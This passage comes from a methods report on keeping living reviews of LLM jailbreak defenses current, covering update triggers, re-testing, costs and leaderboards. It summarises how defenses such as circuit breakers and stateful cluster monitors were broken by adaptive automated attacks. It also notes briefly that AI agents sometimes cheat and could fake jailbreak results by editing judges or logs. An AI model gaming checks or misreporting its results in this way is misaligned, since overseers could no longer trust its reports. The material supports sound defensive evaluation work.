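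For circuit breakers, the paper reports a significant reduction in the success of most attacks. But because of the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, their entries in the matrix would be "broken" from the automated column onward. Some of the 13 attacks revise their prompts after each answer, but they are general methods that don't target a particular defense. Xu and colleagues write that both kinds of defense still need testing against attackers who adapt to them. Their results are most useful as entries for the two weaker classes of attacker, and the filter's cell for an expert team should stay marked "untested" until such a team has attacked it.

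## Deciding when new evidence calls for an update

A better attack can overturn a verdict of "held", so a living review team has to decide every month whether new evidence changes any of its verdicts. Reacting to every new paper would exhaust the team, but waiting for the next scheduled version could leave a broken defense marked as "held" for months. Medical reviewers have measured how quickly their conclusions go out of date.

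### How soon medical reviews go out of date

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, studied 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005. They used survival analysis to estimate how long reviews lasted before there was a signal that they needed updating. Some signals were quantitative, such as a main result that gained or lost statistical significance, or an effect that changed by at least half. Others were qualitative, such as new information about harm.

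A signal appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time to a signal was 5.5 years. But 15% of the reviews had a signal within a year of publication, and 7% already had one when they were published. Those 7% had gone out of date while their authors were writing them up or waiting for a journal to publish them. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of 8.0 months between last search and publication in 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011. The longest gap was nearly four years.

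Reviews whose original studies disagreed had signals that they needed updating at about twice the rate of other reviews. A team reviewing jailbreak defenses could reasonably watch a defense more closely when its test results conflict.

Another medical signal, the "pivotal trial", would work badly for jailbreak defenses. Shojania (2007) defines it as a trial at least three times as large as any earlier one, or one published in any of five leading journals. A rule based on size or prestige could easily have missed the first study to break circuit breakers, a preprint by Li and colleagues with 240 harmful requests.

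Updating every review on a fixed schedule wastes effort. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, of which 293 had an update by June 2017. Of the 204 updates with a meta-analysis of the main outcome, 111 added no new trials to that analysis, and only 8 (4%) changed the conclusion. This is consistent with the 57% above because the two studies defined a change differently, and Shojania and colleagues looked for new evidence whether or not anyone had updated the review. Together, the studies suggest that reviewers should look for new evidence often but rewrite a review only when the evidence requires it.

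### From a new study to an update

Garner and colleagues recommend three steps for deciding whether to update a review. Reviewers first check that the question still matters, that people use the review, and that its methods were sound. They then look for new studies, new methods and new information about old studies. Finally, they judge whether any of this would change the review's findings or its credibility.

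Credibility can justify an update even when the findings stay the same. A review of mass deworming had found little or no effect, and a trial with two million children found the same. The reviewers added it anyway, because readers would not have trusted a review that left out such a large trial. New information can also reduce confidence in an old study. A follow-up paper on a cancer drug revealed a flaw in the original trial, and the risk of bias for several of the trial's results went from unknown to high.

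A team can fix update triggers in advance even if, as Garner and colleagues conclude, "mechanical rules appear unworkable". The protocol can specify which events oblige the team to act, and how soon, and leave the decision about whether to update to the reviewers' judgment. Such rules mainly prevent a team from ignoring an inconvenient result.

In the e-cigarette review, Butler and colleagues sort each monthly search into one of three outcomes:

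- If the search finds nothing new, the team announces that.
- If it finds new studies that don't affect the conclusions, the team also extracts their data, appraises them and posts links to them.
- If the new evidence could change a conclusion or its certainty, or covers something new that matters to readers, the team also starts a full update.

The first study in pregnant women or a study of a newer type of device would count as something new. For jailbreak defenses, the equivalents are the first test by an expert team and the first test on a new model.

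The e-cigarette team aims to publish each full update within three months. Once an update is under way, the team stops it only for evidence that would change the main conclusions again, such as a new sign of serious harm. The team published these stopping rules before the living review began, and the rules cover only the review's three main comparisons and most important outcomes.

The same rules could prevent a large review of jailbreak defenses from ever being published. Suppose a review has 30 verdicts of "held", and each has a 50% chance of being overturned within a year. The chance that all 30 survive the three months an update takes is about 0.6% (0.5^(30 × 3/12)), so the rules would nearly always halt publication. A single verdict has an 84% chance of surviving the same period. The team should therefore update one defense at a time, and publish on schedule with a warning if a new break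 arrives too late to appraise.

### Why repeated analysis raises false alarms

A standard significance test has a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists. If a team repeats the test every month on all its data so far, and the data arrive in equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* cites a warning that endless updating with standard tests eventually produces a false positive.

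Sequential methods use a stricter standard for each test so that the chance of a false alarm stays near 5% over the whole series. Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical methods for updating meta-analyses*, applied four of these methods to 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding ulcers. With a standard test, the benefit became statistically significant after four trials. Trial sequential analysis, which requires very strong evidence at first and less as the data approach a planned total, needed 10 trials to reach a conclusion. The other methods needed 11 to 17. The full set of trials confirmed the benefit, so in this case the stricter standards only delayed the correct conclusion.

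Natarajan and colleagues explain that a review doesn't need a correction if it only summarizes the current evidence, but a correction can matter if a result triggers a decision. A report for Cochrane's scientific committee also lists the criticism that sequential methods encourage people to divide results into "significant" and "not significant".

Trial sequential analysis needs a planned total, which a review with no end date doesn't have. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2025) describes a method that allows any number of tests at any time. The reviewers imagine betting €1 against a claim, at odds that are fair if the claim is true, and reinvesting whatever they have after each result. If the claim is true, the chance that they ever reach €20 is at most 5%, however often they test.

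In the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine trial, 8 of the 170 people who caught COVID-19 were in the vaccine group. A bet against the claim that the vaccine was at most 30% effective would have turned €1 into about €118 million. In a less successful vaccine trial, with 83 of 228 cases in the vaccine group, the same bet would have turned €1 into €1.84. That result is inconclusive, but the bet could continue from €1.84 with data from another trial.

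The same bet works for a jailbreak defense. Suppose a company claims that copied public attacks succeed on at most 10% of harmful requests, and the reviewers suspect that the real figure is 20%. Each successful attack doubles their money (0.20 / 0.10), and each failed one multiplies it by 0.89 (0.80 / 0.90). In the first month, 5 of 25 attacks succeed, and the €1 grows to about €3. In the second month, 6 of another 25 succeed, and the total reaches almost €21, which is enough for the reviewers to reject the company's claim.

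Sequential methods are most useful for average success rates and for rates close to a threshold. A claim that no attacker can get past a defense needs no significance test, because one confirmed break refutes it.

### What delay costs

The formula below shows how searching and publishing schedules affect a review. It assumes that every verdict is correct on the search date and that verdicts then fail at a constant rate λ. Searches come every *T* months, and the team publishes the results *L* months after each search. Readers therefore see evidence that is between *L* and *L* + *T* months old. The chance that a verdict is still correct after *t* months is e^(−λt), and averaging over those ages gives the share of verdicts that are out of date:

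$$\text{share out of date} = 1 - e^{-\lambda L}\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

If half of the verdicts fail within 12 months, λ is ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058 per month. For a yearly search published immediately, λ*T* is 0.693, and the share is 1 − 0.5 / 0.693, or about 28%. The table also covers faster and slower failure rates.

| Schedule | Half fail in 6 months | Half fail in 12 months | Half fail in 24 months |
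|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly search, published at once | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Monthly search, published five months later | 47% | 27% | 15% |
| Yearly search, published at once | 46% | 28% | 15% |
| Yearly search, published five months later | 70% | 46% | 27% |

Searching monthly but publishing five months later is hardly better than searching yearly and publishing at once. Readers see evidence that is on average 5.5 months old with the monthly search and 6 months old with the yearly one. If the January 2026 catalogue had used monthly searches but kept its five-month gap between search and publication, about 27% of its verdicts would have been out of date on average, even if all had been correct on the search date.

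Such a delay matters less for medical reviews. If half of their conclusions still hold after 5.5 years, searching monthly and publishing the results five months later leaves only about 6% of them out of date. For jailbreak defenses, publishing quickly matters as much as searching often, and a short warning is much quicker to publish than a new version of the review.

### How long real defenses have lasted

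The 12 months in this example is an assumption. There doesn't seem to be a survival study of jailbreak defenses like the one by Shojania and colleagues, but the dates of a few known breaks give a rough idea. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) provides some of these dates. It studies stateful defenses, which compare each query with earlier ones to catch an attacker who keeps trying small variations. Two of the defenses it describes protected image classifiers.

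| Defense | First posted | Published break | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | August 2024 | 2 |
| Online cluster monitor (stateful, for language models) | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | October 2025 | 19 |
| Blacklight (stateful, for images) | June 2020 | March 2023 | 33 |
| Stateful detection (for images) | July 2019 | March 2023 | 44 |

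The five defenses lasted about 21 months on average before someone broke them. If the failure rate is constant, half of such defenses would fail within about 14 months, but with only five cases, that 14-month figure could really be anywhere from about 7 to 44 months. The sample includes only defenses that someone broke, which makes defenses look shorter-lived than they are. But someone may also have broken a defense earlier without publishing, which would make it look longer-lived than it was.

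Breaks also don't arrive at a constant rate. In medicine the rate starts low, probably because trials take years, and only 4% of the reviews had a signal within a year of their last search. But attackers can start on a new jailbreak defense immediately. A defense that has survived two years of serious attacks is probably less likely to fail next month than one posted last week.

Breaks also come in groups. Nasr and colleagues published results against twelve defenses on the same day, and one attack broke both image defenses in the table. The share of outdated verdicts can therefore stay low for months and then jump, and a long-run average does not show this pattern.

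Finally, the formula assumes that each search finds every published break and that the original verdicts were right, which the catalogue's 2% figure for circuit breakers was not. The formula applies mainly to verdicts of "held", since a sound verdict of "broken" can be final.

### Triggers in three tiers

A team can respond to new evidence at three speeds. The deadlines here are suggestions, which a team should adjust to its size.

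The fastest response is for the team to post a warning beside the verdict within three working days. The warning gives the claim, who made it and what evidence is missing, but the verdict stays the same. The next fastest is a revised entry within four weeks, for which two people extract and appraise the new result and the team changes any verdict that depends on it. The slowest is a full re-synthesis within three months, with the team re-appraising all the evidence on a defense or a family of defenses.

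| Event | Warning within days | Revised entry within weeks | Full re-synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible break | On the verdict for that class of attacker and stronger ones | When the team has enough detail to fill in an entry | If the attack probably works on related defenses too |
| Changed model or defense | On verdicts for the old version | A new row for the new version, marked "untested" | If most entries concern the old version |
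| New class of attacker | On every "held" that it could overturn | As tests come in | Yes, because the matrix needs a new column or definition |
| Discredited judge or benchmark | On every verdict that relies on it | Where people can re-score saved outputs | If several verdicts depend on it |
| Retraction | On every verdict that uses the study | Verdicts recalculated without the study if its data are unreliable | If the same authors' other studies are also in doubt |
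| No serious test for six months | None | Certainty lowered by one level; "unclear" after twelve months | No |

It matters to users whether a defense has been broken or has only changed. When a company replaces a model, the old verdict may still be correct, but it no longer describes the product people are using. The team should post the warning on the day of the release, since it doesn't need a test to know that its evidence is about an older version.

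New attackers can overturn verdicts that were reasonable when reviewers made them. Sabolić and colleagues describe an automated attack from 2026 that beat classifiers that had resisted human attackers. Reviewers who had marked such a classifier as "held" against skilled people could have left that entry alone, but would have needed to add a warning about automated attackers. If the new attack is cheap and public, people who copy published attacks can soon use it too.

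A discredited judge or benchmark can affect more verdicts than any single break. Of the 88 studies in the January 2026 catalogue, 25 relied on the same automated attack or on the harmful requests published with it. If someone showed that many of those requests were harmless, reviewers would have to check all 25. They can do this quickly only if each entry names its judge and its collection of requests.

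A change in the team's own methods can have a similar effect. Natarajan and colleagues describe a living review of psoriasis treatments that switched to a new version of its risk-of-bias tool. The switch moved 45% of trials into a different category for one measure of improvement, and 60% for serious side effects. A team that changes its appraisal tool should therefore re-rate old and new studies together. Otherwise, a verdict may change only because the tool changed.

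When a study is retracted, Garner and colleagues advise first finding out why. If the researchers invented their data, reviewers should remove the study from the analysis, record the removal, and decide whether to keep other work by the same people. An honest error may affect only one of several results. In either case, the study's entry should stay visible, with a note explaining why the verdict changed.

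The time limit is the only trigger that needs no new evidence. If half of all "held" verdicts fail within twelve months, about 29% fail within six, which is why the table has two limits. The limit should run from the last serious attempt to break the defense, not from the last search. Otherwise, a team could keep a verdict current for years by searching every month and finding nothing. A fixed limit is crude, and a team may prefer a longer one for defenses that have already survived several strong attacks.

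The search schedule can change with how quickly new evidence appears. Juul, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, planned to search weekly and to discuss each month whether weekly searches were still necessary. A review team could do the same after a major new attack, then return to monthly searches when new results become less frequent.

### Two reports from 2026

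Sabolić and colleagues' own experiments, posted in November 2026, are a good first case to apply these rules to. They built a version of the online cluster monitor, which groups similar queries from all users and blocks any group that looks like an attack, and tested it on 35 harmful requests chosen because they were difficult for one of the team's automated attacks. The monitor reduced the success rate of one existing automated attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%.

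The researchers then adapted the attacks to the monitor in two ways, and all four combinations succeeded on 97–100% of the requests. Another attack, meant to make the monitor block harmless users, roughly doubled the share of harmless queries it blocked. Even without this attack, the monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for a filter that judged each query separately.

This result should lead to a revised entry within four weeks. The preprint gives the models, the requests, the query budgets and the rule for success, so reviewers can fill in most fields. The copy of the monitor also stopped the unadapted attacks, which suggests it wasn't simply weak. The researchers didn't release the attack strings, so nobody can repeat the exact test, but this is no reason to wait. Reviewers can ask to inspect the logs privately and note in the entry that they haven't reproduced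 the result.

The entry should be narrow because an attack counted as a success when the monitor let a harmful request through, and nobody checked whether a model would have answered it. The verdict should be "broken" for this version of the monitor against automated attackers, with a note that it doesn't cover a complete product. The reviewers also have to estimate the cost of the attacks, since one could use up to 250,000 queries per request and might exceed the $10,000 limit for that class of attacker.

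The result doesn't refute the claim made for the original monitor. The monitor's developers designed it to catch attackers who split a harmful task across many accounts, but Sabolić and colleagues tested it against attackers who keep refining a single request. If the review already lists the monitor as "held" against split tasks, that verdict can stay.

A second stateful design also failed, with an attack succeeding on 94% of requests, so other defenses that group queries by similarity deserve a note. A full re-synthesis would go too far, because the researchers built both designs from general-purpose models and acknowledge that classifiers trained for the task, or defenses that link queries in other ways, might do better. They also did not test any company's deployed system. The preprint's title, which says that such defenses "won't prevent" these attacks, is broader than this evidence.

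The second report, the July 2026 news story about Cisco's jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, justifies a warning within days. The claim is specific, it comes from a named company that reviewers can question, and it concerns products that many people use. The jailbreaks took little effort, at most five turns of conversation, so the warning belongs on verdicts about skilled individuals as well as expert teams.

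The team has to know the model versions, the judge and how successes were counted before it can revise the entry. It can then write a separate entry for each model. If Cisco doesn't provide these details, the team should eventually remove the warning and record the claim as unresolved.

A claimed universal jailbreak is harder to assess when the method is unpublished. Suppose a researcher announces one for the hypothetical Layered System L and withholds the method to prevent misuse. That may be responsible, but someone with no jailbreak could make the same announcement. The reviewers could ask for complete, dated logs, or ask the company whether it has reproduced the attack. They could also send the researcher new test requests that the system normally refuses but that would be harmless to answer in full, and see whether the system answers them.

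A screenshot with no version or date would stay in the log of unconfirmed leads. Private logs that two reviewers find convincing would justify a warning. If the company confirmed the break, or the researcher succeeded on the new requests while being observed, the team could revise the entry without publishing the method. If the claim remained uncertain and the defense was important, the team could also commission a test.

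### False alarms and missed breaks

Anyone can announce a break, and some people have reasons to announce a false one. A competitor might want to discredit a rival's filter, and an attacker might hope a company will replace a good defense with a worse one. If the team posted a warning after every announcement, such people could control what the review displays. But if the team waited for complete proof, readers might rely on a broken defense for months.

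How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a month without a warning about a real break does nine times as much harm as a month with a false warning. The team should then post a warning whenever it thinks a reported break has more than a 10% chance of being real. Wrongly changing a verdict to "broken" is more serious than posting a false warning, because operators may switch off a filter that was protecting them. If that mistake is as harmful as leaving a wrong "held" in place, the team should change the verdict only when the break is more likely real than not. Most teams will want stronger evidence than that, since the warning protects readers in the meantime.

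Too many false warnings would also teach readers to ignore them. Suppose a team sees 20 claims a month, of which 2 are true. If it posts a warning for every claim, 90% of its warnings are false. Now suppose a quick check lets through 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. The team then posts about 5 warnings a month (1.8 true and 3.6 false), and a third of them are correct. But the check also delays a warning about a real break roughly once every five months.

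The check should rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as complete logs or answers to the reviewers' own requests. A claimant's reputation can help, but a strict reputation test would exclude the anonymous amateurs who sometimes find real breaks. A company has an interest in the outcome, so it should have to support a denial with evidence, such as a failed attempt to reproduce the attack on the same version, before reviewers remove a warning.

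Every warning also needs an expiry date, for example 30 days after the team posts it. By then, the team must confirm the claim, reject it or move it to the list of unresolved claims. Without a deadline, one false announcement could damage a defense's reputation indefinitely. The team should also log how each warning ended and how long each real break went without a warning, so that after a year these records can replace the guesses in the example above.

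## Re-testing defenses without waiting for new papers

Most update triggers depend on someone else publishing a result, but a team reviewing jailbreak defenses can also run tests itself. A small team can often repeat a test within days, for a few thousand dollars. Medical reviewers who doubt a trial can ask for its data, but repeating it would mean recruiting new patients and often waiting years.

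Re-testing lets a team fill gaps in its record without waiting for a paper. For example, the team could test the hypothetical Filter F against automated attackers, which hasn't been done yet. The team could also test several defenses under the same conditions, which avoids most of the problems with comparing success rates from different studies.

But re-testing gives reviewers a stake in the evidence. A team that has just spent $20,000 attacking a defense may be reluctant to conclude that its attack was weak. People who didn't run the test should therefore appraise it, using the same risk-of-bias tool as for any other study. Reviewers should also state in the protocol which defenses they will re-test first, such as those that have gone longest without a serious test, because the team may otherwise pick the ones it expects to break.

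### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a standard test that many people can use, and a leaderboard ranks the results. *RobustBench* is an early example from image recognition, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that a program misidentifies it. Researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on the subject, according to RobustBench's website files, but it was unclear which defenses worked. The leaderboard runs the same collection of attacks on every defended classifier. Its developers excluded some kinds of defense that can stop standard attacks from working without being robust. They also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, so that new defenses don't become good only at resisting the standard collection. The project's code last changed on 31 March 2025, according to a September 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software.

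HarmBench and JailbreakBench brought this approach to language models in 2024. HarmBench provides harmful requests, automated attacks and a judge, which researchers can use to test models of their choice. JailbreakBench also has a leaderboard, to which researchers can submit attacks and defenses. In November 2024, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University comparison of 24 models, included HarmBench as one of its five benchmarks. Researchers still use both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, but a benchmark can stay in use long after its last new attack was added. Reviewers should therefore record the date of a benchmark's newest attack, not just its version number.

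No single benchmark has replaced these two. Several organizations now test current models themselves and publish the results.

MLCommons, which develops shared benchmarks for AI, has a jailbreak benchmark called AILuminate. Version 0.5 uses 1,200 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard and compares each model's safety with and without an attack. Of 39 text models, 35 got a lower grade under attack. MLCommons removed the models' names from the results, so readers can't use the results to choose a model. The judge also has a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If that is the share of harmless answers it flags, a model that gave only harmless answers would appear to fail on about 30% of prompts. MLCommons planned a version with names and a better judge for early 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

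Public competitions bring in new attacks much faster. Gray Swan, the testing company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, has run 19 of them since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. In the round of 16–27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Even 0.3% is far from "held" in a review's terms, because with so many attempts it probably means hundreds of successful attacks. Gray Swan uses attacks from the competitions in private benchmarks and has published reports on 78 models. It also lists a result for a model protected by its own defense, Cygnet, and reviewers should note this conflict of interest.

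FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a fixed set of 67 common jailbreak techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because these cost too much to run at scale, but they note that such attacks can work especially well against the most robust models.

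*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the newest leaderboard on 1 December 2026. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of common jailbreak techniques and also measures how often models answer harmless requests. The launch results remain in a separate article, so readers can still check old citations as the leaderboard changes.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What stays fixed | How new attacks enter | Latest known state |
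|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustBench* | Researchers with defended image classifiers | Images and standard attacks | Outsiders can contribute adaptive tests | Code last changed in March 2025 |
| HarmBench | Researchers run it themselves | Requests and judge | Someone has to add them to the code | Released in 2024; requests still in use |
| JailbreakBench | Researchers submit attacks and defenses | Requests and judge | By submission | Released in 2024; requests still in use |
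| AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | MLCommons tests models; outsiders can suggest attacks | Prompts and judge | With each new version | Draft version 0.5 in June 2026 |
| Gray Swan's competitions | Anyone can attack | The models in each round | Constantly, from participants | Round in November 2026 |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | FAR.AI tests models | Requests, techniques and judge | When FAR.AI revises its standard | First edition in July 2026 |

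The newer instruments mostly test whole models with whatever safeguards the company has added. They offer little help to someone choosing a filter for their own chatbot, so a review team's own re-tests are most useful for individual defenses.

### How to run a re-test

Suppose a team wants to test Filter F against an automated attacker. The team first has to get version 1.2 of the filter with the settings its developers recommend. Even if the code is public, they should ask the developers to check the team's copy.

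The team then repeats the original static test, in which 2 of 100 ready-made attacks succeeded. If 5 succeed this time, chance could explain the difference. If 30 succeed, the copy or the original report probably has a problem, and the team should find out which before continuing. Exact agreement is unlikely even when nothing is wrong. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and got success rates that differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by up to 20.

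Before the main test, the team writes down the exact versions of the model and judge, the requests, the attack budget and the stopping rule. Many judges are hosted language models, which companies can change or withdraw, but a judge that the team can download and run itself will stay the same for years. The team should also save every output so it can re-score old results if a better judge appears.

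The main test should use the strongest attacks the team can run within its budget, for example up to 100 attempts on each of 200 requests. A person or a program should adapt at least one attack to Filter F. The team should also run the same attacks against the model without the filter, and against a defense that others have already broken, to confirm that the attacks work.

Next, the team sends the results to the filter's developers and gives them a fixed time to respond, such as two weeks. The developers may notice a wrong setting. The team should publish the developers' reply beside the result but not let them block publication. Timm and colleagues similarly gave companies an unredacted report before release to correct facts and improve security.

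The team adds every result to the record, including each failed attack and its budget. A few years of such entries would help fill the gap left by unpublished failures.

### What a round of tests costs

Testing 10 defenses with 200 requests and 100 attempts per request takes 200,000 queries. The price per query depends on the model and the length of its answers, but FAR.AI's figures allow a rough estimate. Its random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at about $58 each, or about $3,700 in total. The search took at least 40,000 queries, so each query cost at most about 9 cents. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives about 13 cents. Both estimates assume that the total cost covers only the random search. The models ran at their highest reasoning settings in July 2026, so smaller models would probably cost less.

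| Plan for 10 defenses | Queries | Cost at 9–13 cents per query |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check: 20 requests, 100 attempts each | 20,000 | $1,800–2,600 |
| Staged round: as below, but stopping early for 6 defenses | 92,000 | $8,300–12,000 |
| Full round: 200 requests, 100 attempts each | 200,000 | $18,000–26,000 |
| Longer round: 200 requests, 800 attempts each | 1,600,000 | $144,000–208,000 |

In the staged round, the team first tries 20 requests on each defense. If attacks succeed on at least 10 of the 20, the defense is clearly above the 10% threshold for "broken", and the team can stop testing it. The table assumes that six defenses break this way and that the team tests the other four on the remaining 180 requests. Timm and colleagues saved money in a similar way by dropping weak attacks early. Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests for four models would have taken 2.16 million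 queries, but their first stage needed only 240,000.

The costs in the table are upper limits for the defended models, because an attacker can move on to the next request once an attack succeeds. Weak defenses are cheap to test, so most of the money goes to testing defenses that resist attack. The longer round matches the 800 queries per scenario that Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search. Few review teams could afford it for ten defenses, but it may be worth paying for one or two that many people rely on.

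The table leaves out the undefended comparison, the model that writes the attacks, and the staff. Checking the judge's decisions can take a lot of time. In a sample of 600 answers, FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of those that weren't successful jailbreaks. At that rate, it would flag about 4,600 of 200,000 outputs even if no attack worked, and checking them at 2 minutes each would take about 150 hours. The true number of false flags would probably be lower, because the sample contained unusually many flagged answers. The judge also missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so people should check some of the answers it didn't flag too.

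### When the test stops measuring the defense

Public tests become less informative as developers train on them. Hong and colleagues, for instance, released a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts, which is useful for building filters but a poor test of any filter trained on it.

A defense can also overfit to a test it was never trained on. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 100 requests, and the true attack success rate is 10% for every version. By luck alone, the best version will have a measured rate of 5% or less about 70% of the time. If the developer then publishes only that version, the filter will look at least twice as good as it is.

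Private requests reduce both problems, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. But outsiders can't check whether private requests are really harmful, and a company can see them in its logs once someone tests its hosted model with them. A review team could write new requests for each round and publish the old ones. It could also run some public requests too, since a defense that does much better on those than on the new ones has probably been overfitted to them.

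Hosted systems can also change during a test. To detect this, the team can run the same 50 attacks on the first and last days. If 15 succeed on the first day and only 4 on the last, the company has probably changed the system or restricted the tester's account. The team should ask the company which happened. If the team can't find out, it should report results for the two periods separately.

Companies replace models quickly. Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models in the week of 29 June 2026, and by the week of 13 July newer versions of three of them were available to test. An upgrade can also make safeguards worse in some areas. Ten expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5, but random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model.

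If a company withdraws a model, the team should note this in the old entry. For defenses that work on any model, the team can also include the same downloadable model in every round. Results on this model will show whether attacks have improved, because neither the model nor the defense has changed.

### Permission to test

A company's terms of service may forbid bypassing its safeguards, even for research. A tester could then lose an account halfway through a round of testing or face a legal threat. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers also lack a safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find, although companies can usually fix flaws they know about.

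One remedy is a safe harbor, a company's promise not to ban or sue researchers who test in good faith and follow published rules. If the company has made no such promise, the team should ask for written permission that names the accounts, topics and dates and allows the team to publish without the company's approval. The team may still need legal advice, because a company can't waive criminal law or give permission on behalf of other companies whose systems the test might affect.

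Requiring permission also gives the company some control over its own evaluation. It could let in only testers it expects to be lenient, or withdraw access after a bad result. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. If a company refuses permission, the review should state this beside the "untested" verdict. Otherwise, a company that blocks testing would look the same as one that nobody has tried to test.

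Models and filters that people can download and run on their own computers mostly avoid these problems, though their licenses may still set limits. Because they are easier to study, a record built from re-tests will tend to cover them better than the hosted products most people use.

### Re-testing with AI agents

AI agents can now search for attacks with little human help, and they can keep a team's attack collection up to date. The system built by Fang and colleagues took an average of 28 minutes to turn a published attack into a working test, so all 30 attacks took about 14 hours. Engineers used to need weeks or months to add a new attack to a testing framework. For 8 of the 30 attacks, the agents had only the paper and no official code.

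On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the published ones. This small gap is limited evidence of accuracy, because the system made an extra attempt only when an attack fell more than 10 points short, and kept the new version only if it did at least as well. It did not retry attacks that did better than published. The system also rebuilds attacks as published, so someone still has to adapt them to the defense being tested.

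Agents mainly reduce the cost of expert labor. Queries still cost money, and an agent that keeps trying may use more of them than a person would. Twelve full rounds a year would cost $216,000–312,000 in queries. Four full rounds and eight quick checks would cost about $86,000–125,000 and would still test every defense monthly. A team with less money could routinely run only quick checks and save full rounds for major events, such as a new model or a new class of attack.

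Attackers can use the same agents, so a "held" verdict may not stay accurate for as long as it used to. Reviewers therefore have reason to re-test more often, even if each round costs as much as before.

Agents also need supervision because some cheat. In Gray Swan's tests on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. An agent that could edit the judge or the logs might report a jailbreak that never happened. The team should deny it access to both, run it in an isolated environment, and have people confirm every break that would change a verdict.

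### Leaderboard or review?

If re-testing is this easy, a leaderboard might replace the review. It would test every system with the same requests, attacks and judge, whereas reviewers have to combine studies that differ in all three. It could also add a new model within days. Someone who only wants to know which chatbot best resists common attacks is probably better off with a good leaderboard than with a review.

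A leaderboard measures resistance only to the attacks its operators run. One based on the 13 general attacks in the Security Cube tests, for example, would have ranked circuit breakers highly, although adaptive attackers had already broken them. Adding adaptive attacks helps but makes scores less comparable, because each defense then faces a different attack.

The scores also depend on choices that most readers never see. FAR.AI's headline cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks is $24, which is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report also gives a cost of $206 for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. The models rank in the same order under all three calculations, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

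A review can include evidence that no leaderboard produces, such as a bounty result, a government test or a single break by an expert who spent months on it. Reviewers can also appraise the leaderboards and warn readers when one has a poor judge or has stopped adding attacks. Operators can't easily do this for their own leaderboards, and they sometimes sell defenses or depend on companies for access.

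A review works best when combined with leaderboards and re-tests. These can supply most of the entries for people who copy public attacks and for automated attackers, where repeated tests under fixed conditions are most informative. The reviewers then add the evidence on skilled people and expert teams, and decide the verdicts. Since others already run several leaderboards of hosted models, a small team should use their results instead of building its own, and spend its testing budget on individual defenses that nobody else is testing.

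## Publishing, correcting and withholding results

Documents that cite a living review don't change when the review is updated each month. If a company writes in a safety report that reviewers rated its filter "held", its customers need to find the version the company relied on and learn whether that rating still stands. The review team therefore has to publish changes quickly and keep earlier versions available.

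### Where to publish

Journals and repositories identify a document by its DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the document even if its web address changes. Publishers handle the DOI differently when a review changes. Cochrane publishes each update as a new version with its own DOI and links the versions. The BMJ, a medical journal, keeps one DOI for all versions and adds a note to the abstract with the update number, according to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*. The publisher F1000 numbers successive versions of an article. A planned living review of depression treatments, *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression*, will use a similar system to show what was added and when.

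The protocol *Clinical manifestations, prevalence, risk factors, outcomes, transmission, diagnosis and treatment of COVID-19* compares three ways to publish frequent updates. Publishing each update separately soon produces many publications. Revising only the abstract and results takes less work, but the authors have to word the rest of the first version generally enough to fit later evidence. Adding each update as an appendix is easiest, but it leaves the old abstract in place. An outdated abstract would be dangerous in a review of jailbreak defenses, because someone who read only the abstract could rely on a defense that attackers had since broken.

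| Route | How to cite one version | Time for a change to appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane-style versions | Each version's DOI | Months | Too slow for monthly changes |
| Versioned journal article | DOI and version number | Weeks to months | Editors and referees set the pace |
| Repository release | Each release's DOI | About a day | No peer review |
| Website with a change log | Address, version number and date | Minutes | The team could alter or lose old pages unnoticed |

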